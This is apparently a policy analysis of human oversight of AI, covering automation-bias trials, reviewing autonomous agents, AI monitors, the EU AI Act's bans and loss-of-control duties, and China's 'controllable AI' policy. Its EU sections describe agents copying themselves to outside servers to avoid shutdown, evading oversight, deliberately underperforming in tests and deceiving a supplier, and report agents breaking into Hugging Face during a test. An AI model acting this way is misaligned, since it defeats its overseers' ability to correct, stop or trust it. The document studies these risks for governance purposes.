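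The evidence of automation bias is clearer in medicine. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six fictional cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They were free to consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them, and about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for doctors who saw error-free advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. Because the reasoning scores cover all six cases and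 only three had bad advice, the loss on those three was probably larger than 14 points.

This trial comes close to testing an assumption behind Article 14, that a trained person who knows about automation bias can resist it. But the sample was small, and half of the AI's suggestions were wrong, which is an unusually high share. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether overseen AI is better or worse than no AI. Doctors may also be more independent in real clinics. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help could not be reliably told apart from those of doctors who did not. This is some evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

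The strongest evidence in favour of human judgement comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which an algorithm gave workers real-time support as they decided which cases to investigate. Child injury admissions fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm but did not follow the predictions mechanically. Grimon and Mills calculate that people and algorithm together would be more efficient and fairer than the algorithm alone.

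That last comparison is an estimate, because nobody ran the agency by algorithm alone. The trial varied whether workers had the algorithm's support, not whether a law required them to check it, so it is good evidence that people can use an algorithm well but weaker evidence that a mandate makes them do so. Other field research in public administration is less encouraging. In *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to historical data and did not account for context. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave employment caseworkers predictions of how long people would stay out of work, and the caseworkers changed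 their behaviour, but not in the way intended.

Green's claim about ability is therefore too strong as a general rule. People can help when they know things about a case that the machine does not. They do much worse at catching machine errors that look plausible, which is the job oversight laws mostly give them.

These findings also pose a problem for advocates of tool AI. Every system in these experiments was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it displayed advice and left the action to a person. If the person adopts whatever it advises, separating calculation from execution gives little protection. Aguirre expects experts to be able to check the work of a weak system. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Such checks are therefore likely to weaken as systems take on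 harder work.

### Overseeing an agent

The professionals in these experiments judged one recommendation at a time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangements for oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It observes that all three arrangements presuppose a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories and hands the result to a human. An agent, by contrast, proceeds without waiting for a human to act on a result.

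If the test system, the general-purpose agent that works unattended over a weekend, took one consequential step each minute, it would take 3,720 steps between six on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each step would need 31 hours. If the agent worked ten times as fast, the review would take 310 hours, and the agent would spend most of its time waiting for permission.

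Few people could keep this up. Approval fatigue sets in when someone has granted so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. If one step in a hundred is wrong, the reviewer has good reason to expect the next to be sound. Even a tireless reviewer who caught 90% of the errors would miss about four of the 37 that occurred over the weekend.

Some harm also arises only from a combination of steps. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, gives the example of an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each action is routine, but in sequence they can send a company's records elsewhere and destroy the originals. A reviewer who sees one request at a time has no reason to object to any of them. To judge the sequence, she would have to know what the agent was trying to achieve and what it had already done, which would mean doing a fair part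 of its work herself.

A person may also override a system too late. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on the same forum, one commenter says that most companies can show that somebody overrode a system, but far fewer can show that the action could still be reversed at that point.

A customer who approves every step an AI agent takes in effect turns it back into a tool, and loses most of the time it would have saved her. If she only monitors the agent, she can stop it but may learn of a mistake too late. Oversight laws generally let companies choose between approval and monitoring, and the commercial reason for buying an agent is to avoid approving every step.

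### Can better oversight solve the problem?

Defenders of oversight can reply that most of these failures come from poor design. A later trial, much like the Pakistani one, gave 72 doctors optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists did best when a language model reasoned step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well. A better interface can therefore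 reduce automation bias, but a familiar or persuasive one may increase it.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. Overseers also need time and the authority to stop a profitable process, but management may give them neither, since organisations often buy these systems to save labour. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns that systems meant to reduce workload can make officials more likely to defer to them and less able to detect failures.

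Selective escalation is the more promising idea for agents. Software scores every action and sends only the riskiest to a person, much as banks screen payments for fraud. If it escalated 1% of the test system's steps, a reviewer would have 37 to check over the weekend, which would take about three hours at five minutes each. *Article 14 at runtime* recommends this approach, with a measure of uncertainty for each score so that doubtful cases also reach a person. Its author has a tool of this kind to promote and offers no trial of how well it works. The software would also have to assess sequences of steps, because if it scored each step separately, it would miss the steps that a person reviewing them one at a time is most likely to miss.

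A commenter on that post, Remy Wehrung, asks why anyone gave the agent permission to read, export and delete. Withholding one of those permissions would limit the agent's autonomy by design, which advocates of tool AI want to do on a much larger scale.

Green would shift the burden from individual overseers to institutions. Before a government agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with approval. Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana have taken steps in this direction. According to Tech Policy Press, they are building frameworks that include inventories of public-sector AI, impact assessments and requirements for human review. Like Aguirre's safety case, Green's proposal requires evidence before deployment, but it covers one use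 of a system and wouldn't stop a company from developing anything. Green wrote it for public bodies, so applying it to a private company's agent would require a regulator to take the public's place and repeat the review whenever the agent changed substantially.

If an agent acts faster than people can read, only software can monitor every step. In the trial with 72 doctors, a rating built from other AI models improved human judgement, but the doctor still made the diagnosis. A monitor that blocks or permits an agent's actions by itself makes the decision. Wehrung expects companies to use AI monitors to show that they comply with Article 14, and argues in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* that a human need not perform every act of oversight. Another commenter, Mototsugu Shiraki, replies that a monitor can verify that a review took place but cannot supply the reviewer's reasons.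 Article 14 refers to oversight by natural persons, so a monitor alone would not satisfy it, though people could use one as an aid.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes two tests that help to decide whether such an arrangement still counts as human control. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons. "Tracing" requires the behaviour to be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. Suppose the customer sets a spending limit and a monitor blocks any payment above it. This passes both tests, since the monitor applies a rule that she chose and understands. Now suppose the monitor is a language model that judges whether the agent's emails to suppliers have become misleading. Its judgements may follow human standards quite closely, so it could pass the tracking test. It would pass the tracing test only if somebody understood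 how it judged, regularly examined its decisions and could change them. That person might still defer to the monitor, as people tend to do when an AI's judgements are usually right and laborious to check.

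## What do the EU AI Act's bans and general-purpose model rules restrict?

Besides its provisions on human oversight, the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI practices and places special duties on companies that develop the most powerful models. If EU law limited the autonomy, generality or capability of AI, the limit would probably appear in these bans or duties.

### A tool for people

Under Recital 6 of the Act's preamble, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 6 Human-centric technology*, AI should be a tool that serves people and, in the end, improves their well-being. Recital 27 adds human control to this principle.

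Recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles, so no regulator could fine a company merely because its product wasn't a tool for people.

The Act's binding definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), includes autonomy, and the amended text from Osborne Clarke still refers to "varying levels of autonomy". The definition covers both a route planner and an agent that runs for a whole weekend, and it imposes no penalty for greater autonomy.

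### Ten banned practices

Article 5 bans ten practices. Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but authorities could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the package that also delayed the high-risk rules, added the other two, effective 2 December 2026.

| Point | Banned practice | What the ban depends on |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people into seriously harmful decisions | Purpose or effect |
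| (b) | Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that seriously harms someone | Purpose or effect |
| (ba), new | Making realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without explicit consent | Purpose, or a capability without safeguards |
| (bb), new | Making child sexual abuse material | Purpose, or a capability without safeguards |
| (c) | Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality, where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Purpose and consequence |
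| (d) | Predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Purpose |
| (e) | Building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV | Purpose and method |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Purpose and setting |
| (g) | Sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Purpose |
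| (h) | Identifying people remotely in public places in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions | Setting and user |

Most of these bans leave developers free to build the underlying technology. Points (d) to (g) stop a company from selling a system "for this specific purpose", so the company may sell much the same software for another purpose. Point (h) restricts only the police, who may still scan a crowd to find an abducted person, prevent a terrorist attack or find a suspect in a serious crime. They normally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, and they may not make a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based on a match alone.

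The Act's bans sometimes cover the kind of software that tool-AI advocates would permit. For example, a call centre may not use a program that watches workers' faces and shows their manager who looks bored, even though the program is narrow, not very capable, and leaves every decision to the manager. The bans do not cover a general-purpose agent that runs the same company's accounts all weekend.

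The two new bans come closest to limiting capability. Under paragraph 1a, a company may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also may not sell one whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make this a foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, unless the system has adequate safeguards. An image generator sold for making advertisements could therefore be illegal because of what it can do. This resembles Aguirre's definition of a passive system, which also takes account of what users could achieve with modest changes.

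But the ban concerns one kind of output, and the developer can comply by using reliable filters, without making the system less general or autonomous. Article 5 does restrict capability in this narrow way, but none of its bans restricts autonomy or generality as such, or high capability overall.

National authorities share enforcement of the new bans with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. A company that breaches the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's draft guidelines on the bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

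### Could Article 5 ban autonomous AI in future?

Article 5 prohibits practices that by their nature violate fundamental rights and EU values, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Commission will consider adding a practice to the list only if it undermines those rights or values and other EU law does not fully cover it.

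An advocate could argue that building uncontrollable AI threatens the right to life. The second condition would be harder to meet, because the Commission could reply that the rules for general-purpose models already deal with loss of control. Even if the Commission agreed with the advocate, only the EU's legislature could amend Article 5.

There has been little official demand for such a ban. When the European Commission consulted member states in 2025, most saw no need to change the list of banned practices. One suggested banning AI intended to develop or distribute malware, but the Commission thought existing law covered this well enough. Slightly more than a tenth of the 547 responses to a public consultation that summer proposed new prohibitions. The Commission reported that the recurring concerns were emotion recognition (for example in migration), addictive design, scams and degrading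 deepfakes.

About a year later, legislators added the two bans on sexual material. They can evidently extend the list fairly quickly once they agree that a particular abuse is intolerable, but "autonomous AI" would be an odd addition because it is a type of product rather than a particular abuse.

### How the Act singles out powerful general models

The Act's other relevant rules concern general-purpose models. A model is the trained core, such as a large language model, while a system is the product built around it. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models, and the Parliament and member states added them during negotiations.

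The Act regulates general-purpose AI models because of a property of the technology, its generality. The rules cover any model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whatever its developer intends it for. Anyone who sells such a model in the EU must, among other things, document it and publish a summary of its training data.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most advanced models that could spread widely through the EU's market or society. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as those models improve. Under *Recital 111* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a model can also qualify because of its reach, even if its capabilities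 are unremarkable.

Training compute is easier to measure than capabilities, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. In July 2025 all of the leading models exceeded this threshold, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, so developers of unusually limited models have some chance of avoiding the duties.

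Aguirre would require developers to report models above the same threshold. The EU adopted its threshold in 2024, before his essay appeared in 2025, so it was not based on his proposal. He would also cap computation at 10^27, a hundred times the reporting threshold. The Act does not limit how much computation a developer may use.

The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the threshold as subject to stricter rules, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, training data and number of users. In judging capabilities, the Commission may consider how many tasks the model can do without further training, how readily it learns new ones, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Autonomy can therefore help to bring a model under the stricter rules, but no specific level of autonomy triggers them.

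*Recital 110*, in the Act's preamble, states that systemic risks depend partly on a model's autonomy and its access to tools. The risks it lists include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves or train other models, and models that could control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. It also covers disinformation, discrimination and lower barriers to making weapons.

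To address these concerns, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and attack. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* specifies that the developer should evaluate the model in particular before first putting it on the market.

### What developers must do about loss of control

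The Act doesn't explain how to assess a systemic risk. Independent experts filled in the details in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission published in July 2025. The code defines loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories must always assess this risk and three others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

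Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate compliance in another way. Signing doesn't conclusively prove compliance.

A signatory begins by working out how people might lose control of its model. Samwald and colleagues list many possible sources of risk, including the abilities to operate autonomously, plan far ahead, evade oversight, self-replicate and automate AI research. They also list tendencies, such as seeking power or resisting changes to the model's goals, and deployment conditions, such as the tools the model can use and how much human oversight it has. The company uses these sources to write scenarios, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server before an engineer shuts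 it down.

The company then tests the model. Its evaluators must guard against the model deliberately underperforming, and must give it tools and supporting software similar to those it will have in use. A model meant to power an agent must therefore be tested as an agent. This matters because the safety chapter formally applies only to models, and testing a model only as a chatbot would miss most of what it can do as an agent.

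Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. Samwald and colleagues suggest giving them at least 20 working days for most risks, and access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. A company can skip outside testing if it searches properly and finds nobody suitable, or if the model is similar to one already judged safe and scores no higher on relevant benchmarks.

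Before deciding whether the risk is acceptable, the company must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For self-replication, the lowest tier might cover models that fail to copy themselves, the next those that succeed with human help, and the highest those that succeed alone. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate what a model can do and safeguards can fail.

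If the risk is too high, the company can choose its own remedy, but the remedy must work well enough, even against people who try to defeat it. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse requests, and releasing it gradually to vetted users. Their examples do not include limiting the model's autonomy, though a company could do so. The company must then repeat the assessment and, before putting the model on the market, send the AI Office a report justifying its conclusion.

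### Can the rules stop a release?

On paper they can, in two ways. The first is the company's own commitment. Signatories promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, the company must act before it proceeds, if necessary by withholding the model from the market or recalling it. The promise covers development even though the Act mostly exempts research and testing before release.

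This is the strongest language on loss of control in the EU's rules, but the developer sets the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable. It must justify its criteria to the AI Office, so it can't simply declare every risk tolerable. It can release a model once it has completed the assessment and filed the report, without the prior approval that a new medicine needs before it can be sold in the EU.

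The second way is through the Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. Article 93 also lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that ignores such a request can face a fine. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models even before release.

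Fines for breaking the general-purpose model rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is less than half the maximum for the practices banned by Article 5. Relative to its size, a company can be fined more for selling a nudification app than for neglecting the risk of losing control of a frontier model.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In some, the Office asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their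 training data.

By then, two OpenAI models had given rise to more than 700 autonomous agents that together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic had reported similar incidents. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called on developers to get their advanced models under control and warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

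The Commission's next known step was to send more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told reporters in Lisbon that it had written to both companies on 6 November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Both companies had filed reports, but Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

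That last admission shows a weakness of relying on self-assessment, because a developer that doesn't know what its agents have done can't estimate the risk of losing control or report a loss of control. The incidents also happened during testing, when the Act's exemption for research before release might apply, although Virkkunen treated them as reportable.

Virkkunen has gone further in her own opinions. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she is sceptical of the industry's dire warnings, which she thinks may be marketing, but argues that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. The Act contains no explicit rule to this effect. The closest commitment is the signatories' promise to withhold a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, but a company can call a model dangerous and still maintain that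 its safeguards are sufficient.

### Where "loss of control" came from

Recital 110 attributes its list of dangers to "international approaches". Much of the list closely follows the code of conduct for AI developers that G7 governments published in October 2023, including passages on self-replication, control of physical systems and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The phrase about unintended issues of control appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU issued at a summit in Britain days later. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act that December.

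The immediate source was therefore diplomatic. Researchers probably influenced those texts indirectly, because they had spent much of 2023 warning publicly that people might lose control of advanced AI. But their warnings supported several remedies, including better testing and more safety research, and neither text proposes a tool-only rule.

The link is much more direct in the code of practice, which names control as a risk and defines it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a leading advocate of AI that isn't an agent, was one of the safety chapter's three chairs. In early 2025, during the drafting, he and several colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. The other chairs were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Six vice-chairs worked with them.

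The chapter's account of the risks shows Bengio's influence. It refers to misalignment, power-seeking and attempts to evade oversight, all familiar terms in AI safety research. It also lists "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as one option among several possible safeguards. Bengio, Tegmark and others had promoted this approach in 2024, and it resembles the guarantees Aguirre wants. The list does not include Scientist AI, and a developer may build an agent without explaining why a non-agentic system wouldn't be enough.

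In a July 2025 press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the European Commission named loss of control over a model among the systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate.

### The test system under the Act

The Act allows the company that built the weekend agent to train it. If the company uses more than 10^25 operations to train its own model, it must notify the Commission but does not need a licence. If it builds the agent on another company's model, the duties described above fall mainly on that company.

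The company may also sell the agent. If it has signed the code and developed the model itself, the agent's ability to work alone for days, use many tools and move money would count as possible sources of risk, so the company would have to test for loss of control with those tools available. If the agent sometimes evaded a shutdown command, the company might deny it access to outside servers, retrain it or install software that blocks suspicious actions. Denying access would make the agent a little more like a tool. But the company could choose either of the other remedies, which would leave the agent just as autonomous, if it showed that the remaining risk was acceptable.

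The customer can leave the agent running until Monday, because the model rules bind developers and don't limit how long a customer may leave a product unattended. Article 5 could still apply to the agent's conduct. If the agent deceived a supplier's employee into a decision that caused serious harm, the ban on manipulation might apply to the company even if nobody intended the deception, because it covers effects as well as objectives. If the agent could produce sexual images of real people, the company would also need safeguards against that.

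The EU still has no special regime for agents, but when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises both, according to Mondaq. This helps because the same officials could examine the model's risk report and the agent that customers use.

### Partial adoption, or ordinary product safety?

The EU has arguably adopted part of the tool-only programme. Product safety law usually starts from a product's purpose, but the model rules apply because a model is general and highly capable, and autonomy can count towards the stricter classification. All three of Aguirre's properties therefore play a legal role. The EU also names loss of control as a hazard, which is unusual for a regulator.

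The procedure also resembles RT-2, the tier in Aguirre's scheme for systems that are strong in two properties. RT-2's main requirements are registration, a safety case and audits, which correspond roughly to notification, the report to the AI Office and outside evaluation.

However, almost every step these rules require has a counterpart in older rules for machinery and consumer goods. Under those, the manufacturer identifies hazards, reduces them to an acceptable level, keeps records, watches for accidents and recalls the product if necessary. Autonomy is one of many listed risk factors, along with the number of business users and poor cybersecurity. A developer can usually respond to any of them with better safeguards, without changing the kind of product it sells.

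The product-safety reading fits the legal text better. Aguirre would require a regulator to approve any system that is strong in all three properties before anyone trained or deployed it, whereas the EU lets the developer make the first judgement and steps in afterwards. The EU shares the advocates' worry about control but does not accept that autonomous general systems should be forbidden by default.

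The Commission could still move the law toward tool-AI principles without new legislation. It might evaluate a model, decide that the risk of losing control was too high while the model could act for days without approval, and have it withdrawn until the developer reduced that autonomy. For that model, this would be close to a tool-only rule. The developer would probably argue that better monitoring could make the model just as safe, and the Act has no clear test for when monitoring is not enough.

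## What does China mean by controllable AI?

EU law requires model developers to assess loss of control as one of several hazards. Chinese officials talk about control far more often. *Kekong* (可控), usually translated as "controllable", appears in many Chinese AI policy documents, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an international conference that AI should be a tool for humanity and always under human control. *Kekong* has several senses, and most have little to do with how an AI system behaves, although in English this language sounds much like the case for tool AI.

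### Four senses of one word

Chinese policymakers use "control" to mean widely different things, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) writes in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum. Her examples are political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. A fourth sense, the one that matters for tool AI, is people's ability to direct and stop a system.

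The preference for domestic technology goes back to older policy on computer security. In September 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to adopt "secure and controllable" information technology, with a target of 75% by 2019, according to Schaub (2015), a lawyer's guide to the rules. More detailed procurement rules followed in December and included the filing of source code, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015). Schaub did not think "secure" necessarily confined banks to Chinese suppliers. But the US-China Business Council, in *Technology Security and IT in China* (2016), complained that the phrase was ambiguous and that the government was using it to promote domestic products. The concern in that debate was that a foreign supplier might hide a back door in a product or cut off support, not that the technology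 might act on its own.

The same idea now applies to AI. MERICS (2025) reports that Beijing, faced with American export controls, has made "independent and controllable" AI a key objective. An agent that ran entirely on Chinese chips and software could be controllable in this sense even if nobody could stop it.

Cybersecurity overlaps with domestic supply, since both concern back doors, but it also covers stolen data and tampering by outsiders. Political control concerns what a model tells its users. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, identify control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI regulations to date. To a censor, a controllable model is one that refuses or evades questions about Tiananmen and Xinjiang, or repeats the state's account, as leading Chinese language models do according to tests cited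 in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety from accidents and security from attack, so the "safe and controllable" AI of a 2026 policy and the "secure and controllable" software of a 2014 banking rule can both translate the same four characters (安全可控). Senior leaders promised for years to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the context suggested that they meant national security and sovereign control more than the technical safety of the systems.

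### From ethical norms to a warning about loss of control

The official texts also differ in legal force.

| Date | Text | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms for AI | Expert committee under the science ministry | Voluntary principles |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government | Diplomatic proposal |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Cybersecurity standards committee | Technical guidance |
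| August 2025 | AI Plus Opinions | State Council | Policy for ministries and local governments |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Cybersecurity standards committee and national computer emergency centre | Technical guidance |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law takes effect | National legislature | Binding |
| May 2026 | Opinions on AI agents | Cyberspace administration and two other agencies | Policy for ministries |
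| July 2026 | Rules on human-like AI services take effect | Cyberspace administration | Binding |
| October 2026 | Additions to the export-control list | Commerce and science ministries | Draft, with an interim registration duty in force |

The 2021 norms already include the behavioural sense of control. Under them, people should be free to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction or halt a system at any time, and AI should always remain under human control. The 2023 Initiative repeats the phrase about human control and calls for AI to become steadily safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report from the state research institute CAICT, quotes the latter passage. When Xi promised human control in 2026, the phrase had therefore been official language for almost five years. Neither the norms nor the Initiative sets a technical requirement that a developer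 could be tested against.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) is more specific. It lists about two dozen risks, the last of which is that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from people. It classes this as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order. For that whole category, it proposes two technical measures: filtering data and outputs to prevent discrimination, and emergency controls for AI in key sectors. Only the emergency controls would help against a system that was copying itself.

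The AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to a design limit in its measures against criminal misuse. It says providers should remove features that people might abuse, and that AI systems "should not provide services that go beyond the preset scope". This would limit a system's generality only if the provider chose a narrow scope, and the maker of a general-purpose agent could define the scope as office work of any kind. The framework also proposes registering systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, similar to the EU's notification rule, but it gives no number.

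China's AI Safety Governance Framework advises users in government, infrastructure and health to record when people reject an AI's decision, analyse the disagreements, and stay able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods. This advice is better than much Western law in one respect, because an agency that followed it could find out whether its overseers catch real errors. Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not require deployers to show this.

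The same document also treats foreign export restrictions, including American ones, as an AI safety risk because they could interrupt the supply of chips and software. It lists this risk alongside loss of control over AI, and "controllable" AI is its remedy for both.

### What Framework 2.0 recommends

A year later the standards committee and the computer emergency centre published a second version, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. Contributors included universities, laboratories and the companies Alibaba and Huawei. The second version is not legally binding, and the regulator calls it a "technical document" in its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

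Version 2.0 adds a governance principle that *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The drafters also sharpened the older scenario, in which AI could now make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence before acquiring resources and competing with humanity for control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official commentary that the principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival.

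The practical advice includes having people make the final decision at critical stages of an AI system and providing "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and operators should keep logs. The rule about final decisions applies only at critical stages. If an operator applied it to every action, any agent would become a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The drafters left the details to regulators in each sector.

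Those regulators are also supposed to grade AI by risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) lists five levels, from low to extremely serious, and three criteria: field of use, level of intelligence and scale of use. Intelligence is one of Aguirre's three properties, but the other two, autonomy and generality, aren't separate criteria, so a regulator would have to count them under one of those listed. The grade determines how strict the safety measures should be but does not make any kind of system unlawful.

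Such guidance can become law quickly in China. Sheehan and Singer recount that the committee published a plan for turning version 1.0 into technical standards four months after its release, and that standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard on risk grading. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that a version 3.0 followed in September 2026 and extends to agents and open-source models, but this is unconfirmed.

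### Xi's speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Under the heading of security, he called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity". He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. He also urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The official English text is Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*.

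The new element was loss of control (*shikong*, 失控). Xi had raised it in January at a study session of the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top bodies, but in reference to future technologies in general. Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when he applied it to AI specifically. She also notes that he distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", which may indicate concern about flaws in the models themselves as well as their misuse.

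Before discussing security in the same speech, Xi encouraged open source and the use of AI across industries so that "all sectors and businesses can benefit". He praised China's AI Plus programme, which promotes AI throughout the economy, and asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". He evidently used "tool" to describe AI's purpose. He proposed nothing that would make a system less autonomous, general or capable.

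### What the binding rules cover

The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, one of China's main digital statutes, added an article on AI. The article commits the state to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It mostly assigns tasks to the government. It sets no threshold at which a company must stop, and it does not require a person to be kept in charge of an AI agent.

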